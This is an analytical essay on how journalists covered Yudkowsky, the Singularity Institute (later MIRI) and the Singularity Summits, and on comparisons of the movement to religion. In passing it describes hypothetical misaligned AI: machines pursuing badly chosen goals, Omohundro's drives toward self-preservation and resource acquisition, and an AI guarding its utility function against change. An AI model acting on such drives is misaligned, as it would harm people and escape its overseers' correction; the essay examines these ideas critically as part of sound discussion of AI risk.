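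They also got much of the rest. The magazine's writer explained that programmers would need to give a machine good values at the start, "more or less right now", so that it would not later *want* to do harm. To show why such values might last, the writer gave the example of Gandhi, who would never willingly take a pill that turned him into a killer. Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2006 about a pill that would make him enjoy murder. So a profile can explain the idea in a few hundred words.

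Michael Vassar, the institute's president, had dismissed the writer's political scenarios as anthropomorphism, and the writer replied that nothing is more anthropomorphic than giving an AI human values. But anthropomorphism in Yudkowsky's sense is the mistake of *expecting* a machine to have human motives when nobody put them there. Trying to put them there may be hopeless, but it does not involve that mistake. The writer also objected that Gandhi's pacifism came out of a whole social history and was not "source code". This is a fair point about how hard such values would be to produce, but it does not answer the pill argument, which is about what an agent does with values it already has.

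The writer's strongest question was who would set the initial conditions. In place of Gandhi, the writer pointed to Kurzweil, an adviser to the US Department of Defense, and to Peter Thiel, the investor who helped fund the institute, calling Thiel a "free market xenophobe". This resembles the attention to Yudkowsky's schooling in 2001, but the facts are more relevant because who pays for a machine may well affect what it is for, though not whether a machine with a bad goal would be dangerous. The Maisonneuve article did not mention that Yudkowsky had tried to answer the writer's question in 2004 with coherent extrapolated volition, which was meant to keep the programmers' own preferences out of the result as far as possible.

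The interest in personalities caused other problems. The article named Tyler Emerson as Yudkowsky's co-founder in 2000, but the co-founders were Brian and Sabine Atkins. It also called Yudkowsky's quarrel with Kurzweil partly "a bid for attention". That may be true, but the two men disagreed about whether progress would follow a smooth curve or break away from it, and much of the case for urgency depends on the answer.

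By 2012 the subject had widened from one researcher to a social circle. The New York Observer ran a cover feature called *Faith, Hope, and Singularity*, subtitled "Entering the Matrix with New York's Futurist Set". Someone posted it on LessWrong, the rationality website Yudkowsky had founded, and complained that it did not match the groups they knew in Toronto and Waterloo.

Much of the discussion that followed, under the heading *Article about LW*, was about manners. One commenter thought that anyone who believed the Observer had taken them seriously was "somewhat socially tone-deaf", and another answered that such journalists take hardly anything seriously. A third granted that Yudkowsky was "weird" and considered his openness about it a winning move. A fourth held that a man who sets himself up as an expert on ethics and rationality should expect people to examine his lifestyle and character.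 The article was about people in the community, and in these comments they talked about themselves rather than about what goals an AI might have.

Two months earlier, Wired's British website had run a short article on the dangers of AI built around quotations from researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing it, *Short article on AI in UK online Wired*, called the article probably the best press coverage the institute had received, praising its high proportion of quotation and the fact that the researchers' assertions went unchallenged. The second is a worse reason for praise than the first, because a reader who sees a claim without its critics is hardly better placed to judge it than one who sees only the claimant's biography.

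### Odd credentials as evidence

A profile can lead readers to an inference that the reporter never states. They see that the subject lacks the usual qualifications and holds a very strange belief, and they conclude that the belief is probably false because strange beliefs held by such people usually are. This isn't a stupid rule of thumb, since nobody can examine every theory and most self-taught people who announce the end of the world have been wrong.

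In 2008, Yudkowsky's *Is That Your True Rejection?* discussed the objection he heard most often, "He doesn't have a PhD!" Some people advised him to get one so that others would listen, but he thought that was a bad reason. He suspected that his critics had first rejected the idea because it sounded like science fiction, and had thought of the PhD afterwards. If so, a degree would not have changed their minds. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the critics' psychology, and an objection can be sound whatever prompted it.

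How much the author's schooling matters depends on how much of the argument a reader can check. In the example of the machine that learns to produce smiles and ends up making tiny smiley faces, every step is on the page, so a reader who finds a faulty step can reject the argument without knowing who wrote it. The same is true of the pill example. The first three of the five claims rest mainly on reasoning of this kind, so the author's schooling matters very little to them.

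Yudkowsky's record is fair evidence, however, when he asks readers to trust his judgement. They cannot check a probability he assigns to disaster, a date for the arrival of superintelligence, or a promise that his institute can build a safe one. His record is especially relevant to the fifth claim, whose urgency depends on how fast an intelligence explosion would go. Donors also had good reason to consider the institute's record when it asked them for money. In 2012, Karnofsky assessed the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* for GiveWell, a charity evaluator he helped to run. Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or ones it had never clearly answered in writing.

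Past forecasts are also much better evidence than a missing diploma, because they test the relevant skill. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its argument on such forecasts. After reading years of old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists, its writer had the impression that "some dramatic and confident belief" about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. Shariatmadari (2025) recalled in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

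Shariatmadari immediately added that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and "a serial doom-monger" and still be right. Some simple probability shows why. A reader who hears Yudkowsky's warning should multiply the odds they already gave to disaster by this ratio:

P(he warns, if disaster is coming) / P(he warns, if it is not)

If the researcher would have issued the warning whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is one and the warning doesn't change the odds. A poor record can therefore deprive his warning of any value as evidence, but it can't count against the thesis itself unless he is more likely to warn when there is no danger. His record also doesn't affect the arguments he has written down.

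A researcher's character is even less relevant to whether a machine will keep its goals when it redesigns itself. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer Horgan wrote of the "arrogance of the autodidact", which may be a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's confidence in himself. The LessWrong commenter who wanted to examine Yudkowsky's lifestyle also had a fair case, as far as his teaching on how to live and reason was concerned.

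But a researcher's character can affect support for a cause even if it has no bearing on whether the cause's claims are true. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, another LessWrong post, argues that Yudkowsky's grand claims about his own importance turned people against work on existential risk. It says that listeners who find one of a speaker's claims incredible half-consciously hold it against the speaker, and then against whatever else they associate with him, whether or not the claim is valid. If that is right, a profile that leads with the oddest facts about a man may turn readers against his argument without disputing it, and he does the same when he supplies those facts himself.

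### The profiles of September 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. Four days earlier, The New York Times had run a profile of Yudkowsky headlined *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, which opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that AI had a 99.5 percent chance of killing him. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted the profile as *DoomsdAI*.

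The profile repeats much of the 2001 coverage. It reports that Yudkowsky, now 46, left school after eighth grade, and this time gives the reason, chronic ill health. It also mentions the Extropians and the science fiction he read as a boy. Goertzel, who had endorsed the 2001 book, recalls that the young Yudkowsky seemed to think he was the only person on the planet smart enough to create human-level AI. The reporter dwells on the length of Yudkowsky's writing, as one could have in 2001 with his 740-kilobyte draft, but the examples are now a Harry Potter novel of more than 600,000 words and another piece of fan fiction three times as long. Yudkowsky at first resisted the profile because he thought rational people should care about ideas and not personalities, the same complaint he had made before.

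The main addition is his influence. Sam Altman credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, and in 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind to Thiel, who became its first major investor. Much as the SAT score did in 2001, these facts give readers a reason to think an odd man is worth their time. They are no better evidence for his thesis than the score was, since many influential people have been wrong.

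The reporter also explained far more of the argument than McCullagh had. One paragraph explains "orthogonality", the idea that an AI does not become kinder as it becomes more intelligent, and others cover the paperclip machine and the intelligence explosion. These passages convey the first claim and some of the fifth, but he wrote little about why goals must survive redesign. Writing a profile also encouraged him to credit one man with ideas that several people had developed. He presented orthogonality and "instrumental convergence" as Yudkowsky's terms, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom had introduced both in a 2012 paper.

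According to the profile, Yudkowsky once pursued friendly AI but came to think it difficult, "if not impossible". By then he wanted an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

The reporter put objections to Yudkowsky, which makes the piece more useful than a plain life story. When asked whether progress in understanding the inside of AI models had changed his mind, he compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had cast doubt on rocks falling off cliffs. He stated his confidence vividly, but he assumed that his theory was as secure as gravity, which is what the reporter was asking about. An argument would have needed more space, which the article gave instead to personal details such as his new girlfriend, an erotic novel he withdrew from sale, and the golden top hat he had exchanged for a newsboy cap.

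Some of this strangeness was now deliberate, or at least tolerated. According to *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI believed the public was tired of cautious, focus-grouped language and might respond to someone who spoke bluntly, while more moderate campaigners thought a careful manner preserved access to government and industry. The hat, however, was dropped in preparation for the book tour, as "a result of observer feedback".

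The Spectator's reviewer took the associations further in *The end is nigh*, noting that the Harry Potter story had inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm behind Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency business, and the activist known as Ziz, whose group faces accusations over a string of deaths. Maisonneuve had at least named people who might influence the machine, whereas a novel's readers have no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

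But writers no longer had to begin with Yudkowsky himself. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), published by the news site Semafor on the same day as the Times profile, opened with the warning and then turned to the book's argument. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, mentioned the "prophet of doom" label in passing and went on to the case for it. These writers had a short book with its thesis in the title, which McCullagh had lacked in 2001. Soares explained to the Times how they had kept it short, saying that Yudkowsky "wrote 300% of the book" and that he himself had written "another negative 200%".

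## How coverage of the Singularity Summits joined Friendly AI to immortality

The Singularity Institute also reached the press through the Singularity Summit, a conference it ran annually from 2006 to 2012. About 25 people spoke over two days, and reporters had to describe all the talks under the single word "Singularity", though most had nothing to do with the goals of machines. Readers therefore came across Friendly AI alongside predictions that people would stop dying, that they would copy their minds into computers (uploading), and that the Singularity would come around 2045.

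The case for Friendly AI doesn't depend on any of these predictions. Someone who expects to die at eighty, thinks uploading is impossible and refuses to guess when an intelligence explosion will happen can still worry that a very capable machine will pursue a badly chosen goal. The case for starting work early depends on how fast the explosion would be, not on when it would happen. Uploading could even weaken that case, because if engineers copied human minds well before anyone built a general AI, the first superhuman minds might be people with human motives.

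Friendly AI and immortality are connected, because a superintelligence with good goals might cure ageing. Anyone who believes this has one more reason to want such a machine, so it isn't surprising that many people held both ideas. But the hope of long life depends on somebody solving the Friendly AI problem, which exists whether or not anyone has that hope. A reader who treats the ideas as a single claim will also underrate each one. Three independent claims that each have a one in two chance of being true have only a one in eight chance of all being true, and a reader who finds immortality absurd will give the combined claim no chance.

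### Seven conferences

*Singularity Summit*, MIRI's page on the conference, names MIRI, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel as the conference's founders. They held the first summit at Stanford University. The conference stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2008, then alternated between New York and the Bay Area.

Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets*, for Reason magazine, that about 600 people attended the 2007 Singularity Summit. In *Machine Intelligence*, for Forbes, Myers (2009) reported an audience of more than 800 in 2009 and a weekend ticket price of $498. By 2012 a two-day pass cost $795, according to the opening of a Verge article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with dangers to humanity. Hamdan Azhar, a data scientist who covered the 2012 summit in *Human Immortality*, for Mic, found mostly white men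 between 20 and 40 with some technical background, along with a smaller group of bloggers, journalists and life coaches.

Many speakers did not share the institute's views. Bill McKibben, whom Kurzweil had argued against in his book, spoke in 2006, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2007. Later programmes included the magician James Randi and the quiz champion Ken Jennings. In 2012 the psychologist Steven Pinker talked about the decline of violence and did not mention the Singularity. Azhar pointed out that Pinker had said there was "not the slightest reason to believe" in it.

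Reporters who wrote about immortality at the Singularity Summits were describing a real part of the program. The institute's lists of talks include many on longer life, such as "AI against aging" and a talk on regeneration in mice in 2010, and "Project 'Immortality 2045'" in 2011. Two talks in 2009 dealt with whole brain emulation, the technology that uploading would require. Only three titles in the series contain the word "friendly". Kurzweil is listed in all seven years, while Yudkowsky is missing from the lists for 2008 and 2012.

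### How much of the coverage was about safety

The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* covered the 2010 Summit. Lev Grossman's February 2011 cover story for Time drew on the same conference. The table compares these two articles with those by Myers, Azhar and Bailey.

No published source gives these counts. They come from reading each article's main text, excluding headlines, captions and sidebars. A paragraph counts under "AI goals or safety" if any of it concerns what an AI might want, how it might harm people, or how people could prevent that harm. It counts in the last column if any of it concerns greatly extended life, uploading, or Kurzweil's growth curves and the dates he drew from them. A paragraph can count in both columns, but passing mentions don't count. Another reader's totals could reasonably differ by two or three.

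| Article | Summit covered | Paragraphs | AI goals or safety | Immortality, uploading or Kurzweil's curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey, Reason | 2007 | 22 | 9 | 6 |
| Myers, Forbes | 2009 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| The Independent | 2010 | 19 | 5 | 5 |
| Time | 2010 | 51 | 3 | 20 |
| Mic | 2012 | 23 | 2 | 9 |

The four later articles together have 11 paragraphs on goals or safety and 36 on the other subjects, but 20 of the 36 are in Time. Immortality did not displace safety in every article. In Forbes, neither subject got much space, because Myers wrote mainly about robotic cars, medical implants and Thiel's theory of the credit crisis. The Independent's reporter gave the two subjects equal space. The content of the few safety paragraphs matters at least as much as their number.

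Time had by far the widest reach. Its cover line was "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", and Big Think's *Will You Live Forever* noted that every edition in the world carried it. Grossman gave a careful account of Kurzweil's curves and of research on ageing. He wrote one sentence on Friendly AI, saying that the institute wanted to make sure AI was both developed and friendly. He followed it with a joke that letting a superior life-form into your own biosphere is "a basic Darwinian error". The joke suggests that AI would be a rival species, competing for territory as an evolved animal would, a picture Yudkowsky had argued against in 2001. The other two paragraphs raise the possibility that computers will "turn on humanity" and give Kurzweil's argument that banning technologies would drive them underground.

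Grossman also treated different ideas of the Singularity as one hypothesis. He quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion in full, then moved on to Vinge and then to Kurzweil's smooth curves. Near the end he wrote that strong AI, if it happens, "will arrive gradually, bit by bit", which fits badly with Good's explosion. He did not tell readers that people inside the movement disagreed about this.

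The Independent's paragraphs on safety contain more argument. Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist at University College London, said that AI was so far from being dangerous that researchers needed to do much more work before they could properly analyse the dangers. This is a serious and direct challenge to the claim that safety work must come first. Goertzel took the other side, saying that Kurzweil and others "downplay the irreducible uncertainty" of creating things far more capable than people.

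But the article does not explain how a machine could come to have bad goals. The closest it gets is an interview with David Hanson, who built robots with lifelike faces and called them "empathy machines". He thought people would pick fights with robots they did not regard as family, and that these fights would become more dangerous as the robots became smarter. Hanson was talking about people's feelings towards machines, but a machine trained to produce smiles could be extremely lovable and still end up making tiny smiley faces. The word "friendly" appears only in a sidebar quotation from Hanson, so readers could easily have taken a friendly AI to be a robot with a pleasant manner.

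The only paragraph on safety in the Forbes article quotes Michael Vassar, the institute's president, as saying that people after the Singularity will be "as powerless as jellyfish". Myers named the institute as the event's organiser but did not say what it was for. She balanced the enthusiasts with Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended. He objected to the timetable, saying that AI comparable to a human is very hard to build and not close. The article hadn't raised Friendly AI, so he had no reason to comment on it.

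Azhar did name Friendly AI, under the subheading "Friendly AI is the key to saving the world". Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, had told the audience that a general AI was unlikely to serve humanity's goals by default, and that the solution was to develop new mathematics. Azhar reported this in two sentences, without explaining why it was unlikely or what the mathematics would do. Readers were more likely to remember the scene after Kurzweil's keynote, when a man in his sixties stood up and asked, his voice faltering, "Do you think we'll make it?" Azhar took a few seconds to realise that the man meant immortality.

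Azhar also found a flaw in what he heard. If the Singularity is a break in history, he asked, how could Kurzweil know that health and wealth would keep rising after it? When he asked Kurzweil at the party that evening, Kurzweil replied that the trends would continue. Yudkowsky had pointed to the same conflict in 2007 as his reason for keeping the Singularity schools apart. Without that distinction, Azhar could only conclude that something was wrong with the Singularity in general, and he wondered whether the whole movement was projecting its hopes onto the unknown.

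### Bailey's report on the 2007 Summit

Ronald Bailey, Reason's science correspondent, took a different approach. He opened by asking whether a superintelligent AI would keep people as pets or turn the whole Earth, people included, into material for computing. His second paragraph explained that the institute's chief aim was to make sure such an AI would be friendly to humans. He then gave a paragraph each to the event-horizon, accelerating-change and intelligence-explosion schools, and quoted Yudkowsky's conclusion that they support one another but "don't imply each other or require each other".

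Because Bailey had separated the ideas, he could report a dispute over one of them without casting doubt on the others. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had told the Summit that growth was not speeding up everywhere. World economic output had grown by a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, and life expectancy was not rising any faster either. Kurzweil replied that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality, a point Bailey called excellent. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory had cost $2,275 in 1977, while a basic iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. A machine with bad goals would be just as dangerous whoever was right, and Bailey's readers could see this because he discussed such machines separately.

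Bailey described the talks at length. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued that a self-improving AI would act as an ultra-rational economic agent with drives for efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. The drive to acquire resources could make it dangerously competitive with people, though nobody had made it hostile to them. This account conveys most of the point that an AI can do harm without malice. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, showed the trouble with fixed rules by imagining the Enron fraud judged under the Code of Hammurabi. He wanted to give machines something like a conscience. Yudkowsky asked the audience what values the ancient Greeks would have built into their AIs, and Bailey concluded that those machines would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. The example is a good short explanation of why choosing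 an AI's goals is an unsolved problem.

Bailey explained least well how an AI's goals could survive redesign. He mentioned that a very smart AI able to edit its own code could change its rules, but did not give Yudkowsky's answer that being able to change a goal is different from wanting to. He came close to that answer when he described self-preservation, in which the AI protects its "utility function" (the measure of what it is trying to achieve), but he did not state it. He ended the discussion by urging readers to support the institute's efforts to create friendly AI first.

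Bailey had some advantages. His readers enjoyed arguments about technology, and most of the speakers in 2007 discussed AI. Yudkowsky gave two talks, one on the three schools and another called "The Challenge of Friendly AI". The summit Azhar covered five years later included Temple Grandin on the education of gifted children and Pinker on homicide rates. Bailey's report shows that clear coverage was possible, but it would be unfair to hold every later reporter to the same standard.

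### The institute's share of the blame

The institute put "singularity", a word people already used for several ideas, in its own name and then in the name of its conference. It founded the conference with Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of a different idea from its own, and it invited the speakers. In 2010 Vassar, the institute's president, told The Independent that there were two possible futures. In one, you and everyone you love will be "killed by robots", and in the other you will "live forever". Reporters who joined Friendly AI to immortality after that were following his example. The programme for the same year listed Hanson's talk as "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I.", so the loose use of the term had also appeared at the institute's own conference.

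*The Singularity Wars*, a supporter's short history from 2013, describes the Summit as "always off-topic" for the institute and as its main public relations tool. Well-known people made it seem serious by agreeing to appear, whatever they thought of its views. As a result, many speakers at the 2009 conference seemed to have brought talks they had given elsewhere, with a little about the Singularity added at the beginning and end, according to an observer who followed the first day for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal on technology and society.

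Kurzweil's formal position at the institute was unclear. According to the history, he was on its board in varying capacities until 2010, but a commenter who had looked at the minutes replied that, because of a misunderstanding, Kurzweil had not known he was a member for most of that time. He had little part in the institute's research, but a newspaper reader who saw him named as co-founder and speaking at the summit every year would probably not have known this.

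The institute got the attention it wanted. It still boasts of the Time cover story on its Summit page, though it dates the article to 2010 and does not mention that only one sentence covered the institute's purpose. I think this makes the institute mainly responsible for joining Friendly AI to immortality, and the reporters responsible for how much space they gave each, especially when they left out what the conference's host was trying to do.

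In June 2010 the New York Times ran a long article by Ashlee Vance on the Singularity movement. In a passage that the Buddhist magazine Tricycle quoted, Vance wrote that people and machines would merge so well that ageing and "even death itself" would be things of the past. Some supporters of the institute complained online that the article lumped different ideas together and gave far too much space to Kurzweil. One thought the institute might have to give up the word "Singularity" because people now associated it with utopian storytelling. Another pointed out that only some believers in a Singularity worried about Friendly AI. That is a fair defence of Vance, who was writing about the movement rather than one organisation within it.

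The Verge's article on the 2012 Summit set off a similar discussion. In its headline, which survives in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Rapture of the nerds*, The Verge asked whether the Singularity would "turn us into gods or end the human race". Some supporters objected to a later passage, in which the reporter wrote that he did not come away thinking of the institute as an apocalyptic cult. One suspected that readers would remember the word "cult" and forget the "not". Others thought the article was good by the standards of the press, although one complained of misattributed quotations.

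### The sale of the Summit and the new name

The institute had meanwhile asked its supporters to suggest a new name, in case the old one was driving away people it most wanted to reach. One supporter, replying in *Suggest alternate names for the Singularity*, described a "prestigious academic type" who had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. This is a single anecdote, but it concerns the kind of reader the institute needed. At that point, the institute still thought it almost certainly wouldn't change its name within a year.

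On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the institute's brand and web domain. The university, which Kurzweil had co-founded, taught executives and graduate students about fast-moving technologies and had no particular focus on the goals of AI. It planned to organize future Summits around its own courses, which ranged from energy and medicine to design. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, when the institute set out to study self-improving AI. He would use the money from the sale to expand technical research, and was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

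MIRI (2013) announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January, and kept the same mission. The main reason it gave was that it had agreed with the buyer to end the confusion between two organisations with "Singularity" in their names. In its market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and warned that an organisation's work may change, so the institute wanted a name as general as those of university laboratories. It added that the new name was easy to spell and suited its move towards technical research, now that the Summit had gone to the university and a separate centre had taken over its teaching of rationality.

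The announcement does not mention immortality, Kurzweil or bad press. Given the earlier request for names, reputation probably played some part, but the agreement with the buyer is enough to explain the timing. At least one donor was delighted to see the Summit go. In a comment on the supporter's history, this donor called it bizarre that the institute had given stage time to people who did not really agree with it, and expected to donate more now that it had stopped.

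On 31 January 2013, the day after the announcement, the blogger mathbabe apparently confused the Singularity Institute with Singularity University in the post *Singularity Institute and Google*. The post described close ties between the institute and Google's founders, and cited a 2010 New York Times article as being about the institute's opening. The institute had opened ten years before that article, and Google had been a founding sponsor of the university.

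## The comparison with religion

By the time The Verge's reporter brought up the word "cult" in 2012, writers had been comparing the Singularity with religion for at least fourteen years, often by calling it "the rapture of the nerds".

Some Christians expect the Rapture, in which God takes believers out of the world before its final troubles begin. According to the joke, technical people who no longer believe in God have kept this hope and, because they don't want to die, expect computers to free them from their bodies within their lifetimes. This is a claim about why people believe in the Singularity, and it has no bearing on how to choose a machine's goals.

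### Where the phrase came from

Writers usually credit the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod with the phrase "the Rapture for nerds". A character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) uses it, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*. Shalizi used the phrase in the title of his review of the book, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*.

But MacLeod denies coining the phrase. The question came up in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion of *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic novel Doctorow and Stross had just published. One participant remembered that MacLeod's heroine, Ellen Ngwethu, uses roughly those words to mock a group called the Outwarders. Stross replied that MacLeod had told him he got the phrase elsewhere. Stross couldn't remember where and promised to ask again. Nobody in the discussion named an earlier use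 in print, so MacLeod's 1998 novel is the oldest known source but probably not the original one.

The novel is an odd source to cite against the idea, because the Rapture its nerds expect does happen. The economist Robin Hanson read it two years later and told the Extropians list that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" (Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*). MacLeod's heroine was insulting a dangerous enemy, but later writers used her words to suggest that there was nothing to fear.

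Others were making the same comparison. A June review in the technology magazine Red Herring (1999) opened with the Christian Rapture and its bumper stickers. The review was of a book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had proposed moving human minds into machines.

### The religious language in Kurzweil's books

Critics could quote religious language from the writers' own work. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) collected examples with page numbers. Kurzweil called this work a "spiritual quest" in 1999, and in *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote of the need for a new religion. He also expected intelligence to spread through the cosmos until the universe woke up.

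Kurzweil defined a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This definition fits a convert better than it fits someone who accepts a forecast. He also wrote that evolution moves towards the qualities people attribute to God, such as unlimited knowledge and creativity, but never quite reaches them.

He was just as open about his hopes for himself. In 2024 he told the South by Southwest festival that people would reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2029, after which medical progress would give a diligent person back at least a year of life for every year that passed. Asked whether anyone in the room would live for five hundred years, he answered, "Absolutely." Dying before 2029 "would be a setback", but if that happened he would leave instructions for robots to sort through his belongings, according to *Machines of Loving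 Grace* (2025).

Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be about 81 in 2029 and about 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity, so his hope of seeing it depends heavily on the earlier date. This is a reason to suspect, but not proof, that his wishes influenced his forecast.

### IEEE Spectrum's special report

The best-known attack on these hopes appeared in June 2008, when *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity. The magazine belongs to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and had a circulation of more than 385,000. The journalist Glenn Zorpette called the Singularity "the rapture of the geeks" in his introduction to the report, *Waiting for the Rapture*.

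Zorpette argued that people have always longed to escape death, and that many Singularitarians expect to do so by copying their consciousness into a computer. He asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's claim that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He also gave better reasons, accusing believers of careless extrapolation and a poor grasp of neuroscience, and pointing out that their timetable was conveniently short enough to save them. Several of his contributors agreed that researchers knew almost nothing about how the brain produces consciousness, a serious problem for anyone hoping to copy it within a few decades.

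Zorpette conceded more than his tone suggests. He called the brain a computer and thought it only "a matter of time" before people could re-create all its functions in a machine. He mentioned that some versions of the Singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff", but he did not discuss them, and he never mentioned Friendly AI. The only danger to humanity in his essay is one imagined by science fiction writers, in which machines prey on people.

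He also claimed that a conscious machine was central to every version of the Singularity, which is wrong about Friendly AI. A machine can pursue a badly chosen goal whether or not it has any inner experience, so the mystery of consciousness is no reason to think such a machine would be safe. The essay explains why some clever people hope to live forever, but not why others thought AI might kill everyone.

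### Geraci's comparison with ancient apocalypses

Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, compared the two more carefully. He read popular science books alongside ancient Jewish and Christian texts, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, looking for a shared structure. He called the pattern Apocalyptic AI, and his main examples were two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil.

*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes the pattern in four parts. The popular science writers divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and die. They expect a glorious new world of computation to end this alienation, and they expect people to enter it by uploading their minds. In the ancient version, God defeats evil and gives the faithful new bodies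 in a purified kingdom.

This comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil well but fits Friendly AI badly, because Friendly AI requires neither uploading nor people who resent having bodies. The ancient writers also believed that God had settled the outcome in advance. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns similarly implies a settled outcome, but the Singularity Institute existed because its founders thought the outcome was still open.

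Geraci also claimed that popular science books "help frame public discussion" of robotics for individuals, companies and governments. He pointed out that Congress's Joint Economic Committee referred to Kurzweil in a 2007 report on nanotechnology, and that more than 1,200 people applied for 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate course. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books.

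This shows that the books had many readers, but not that they changed how people argued about robots. The survey reached hobbyists through sites such as robots.net, and those who had read the books did not necessarily believe them. When he visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. He also counted the Spectrum report as a sign of the movement's growing importance, but he acknowledged that most of its contributors opposed the idea, so the report is fair evidence that the movement drew attention but poor evidence that people believed its claims.

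A narrower, more defensible version of his claim is that the popular books largely determined which ideas the critics attacked. Zorpette wrote mainly about the version of the Singularity that promised eternal life, and he named Kurzweil as its leading spokesman. Geraci based his pattern on Moravec and Kurzweil.

Geraci thought the predictions' religious content deserved public debate "whether or not they are plausible", and he did not argue that they were false. Anyone who cites the resemblance to religion as a reason to disbelieve the predictions needs further premises.

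### The argument in three premises

The full argument runs as follows:

1. The movement has the marks of a religion: transcendence, a date, an elect, a judgement, a saviour and donations.
2. People hold beliefs with these marks for comfort, and not on evidence.
3. Other people may therefore discount those beliefs.

The table tests each mark on Kurzweil, on the Singularity Institute and on Barrat's *Our Final Invention*.

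| Mark | Kurzweil | Singularity Institute | Barrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcendence | Yes: people merge with machines and outlive their bodies | Many supporters hoped for it, but the argument does not need it | No |
| A date | Yes: 2045 | It disclaimed any forecast, though its founder had made some | He reported other people's dates |
| An elect | Hardly: anyone who stays healthy until 2029 | A few rescuers, but no separate group of the saved | No: he wanted the public to take part |
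| A judgement | No | Partly: one event that nobody can reverse | Partly, with extinction as the likely result |
| A saviour | Technology in general | A Friendly AI, if people manage to build one | None that he could promise |
| Donations | He sold books and co-founded a university with corporate backing | Yes | No: he sold a book |

Kurzweil's work has the marks of a religion of hope. It most resembles the Rapture in guaranteeing a happy ending. This guarantee contradicts the premise of Friendly AI, because if good machines were certain to arrive, nobody would need to work out how to give them good goals.

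The institute looks more like a group waiting for the Last Judgement. Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, drew this distinction better than Zorpette had. His 2023 essay in The Economist, *The Singularity is Nigh!*, associated Kurzweil with the Rapture and Yudkowsky with "the day of judgment". A small group that thinks a catastrophe is coming, and that humanity has one chance to prevent it, does resemble an apocalyptic sect.

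The Last Judgement sorts people by how they have lived, but a machine with a bad goal would not. If its goal were to make paperclips from everyone's atoms, it would use those of the institute's donors too. A successful Friendly AI would likewise help people who had laughed at the idea, though the institute's supporters might expect credit for the rescue.

The biblical story of Jonah is a closer match. Jonah announces that the city of Nineveh will fall in forty days, its people repent, and God spares them. His warning, like Yudkowsky's, is useful only if people can still change the outcome. The title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is accordingly conditional. A religious comparison can therefore allow for an open future, but it then loses the guaranteed rescue that made "rapture" an effective joke.

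Some of the marks are also too common to distinguish religion from other activities. Hospitals and political parties ask for donations, and climate scientists attach dates to their predictions. The list also leaves out most of what religious people do together, such as worship, prayer, weddings and funerals. Geraci used a broader definition from the historian David Chidester, which describes religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human "with respect to the superhuman and the subhuman". That would make transhumanism a religion, but a definition this broad would also cover a good deal of writing about human evolution, so finding that a belief qualifies reveals little about it.

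### Comfort as an explanation

The premise about comfort is most plausible for Kurzweil. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, observed that people who predict a utopia always expect it to come before they die. Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, pointed out in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Kurzweil takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day to avoid dying just before the machines arrive. Epstein thinks that because human life is short and beyond our control, people imagine powerful beings who are interested in them.

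But Kurzweil also offered evidence, which critics such as Norvig could dispute with other evidence. Kurzweil's wish to live forever may have made him trust his own curves too much. That is a reason to check them carefully, but nobody can tell whether they are accurate by examining his wishes.

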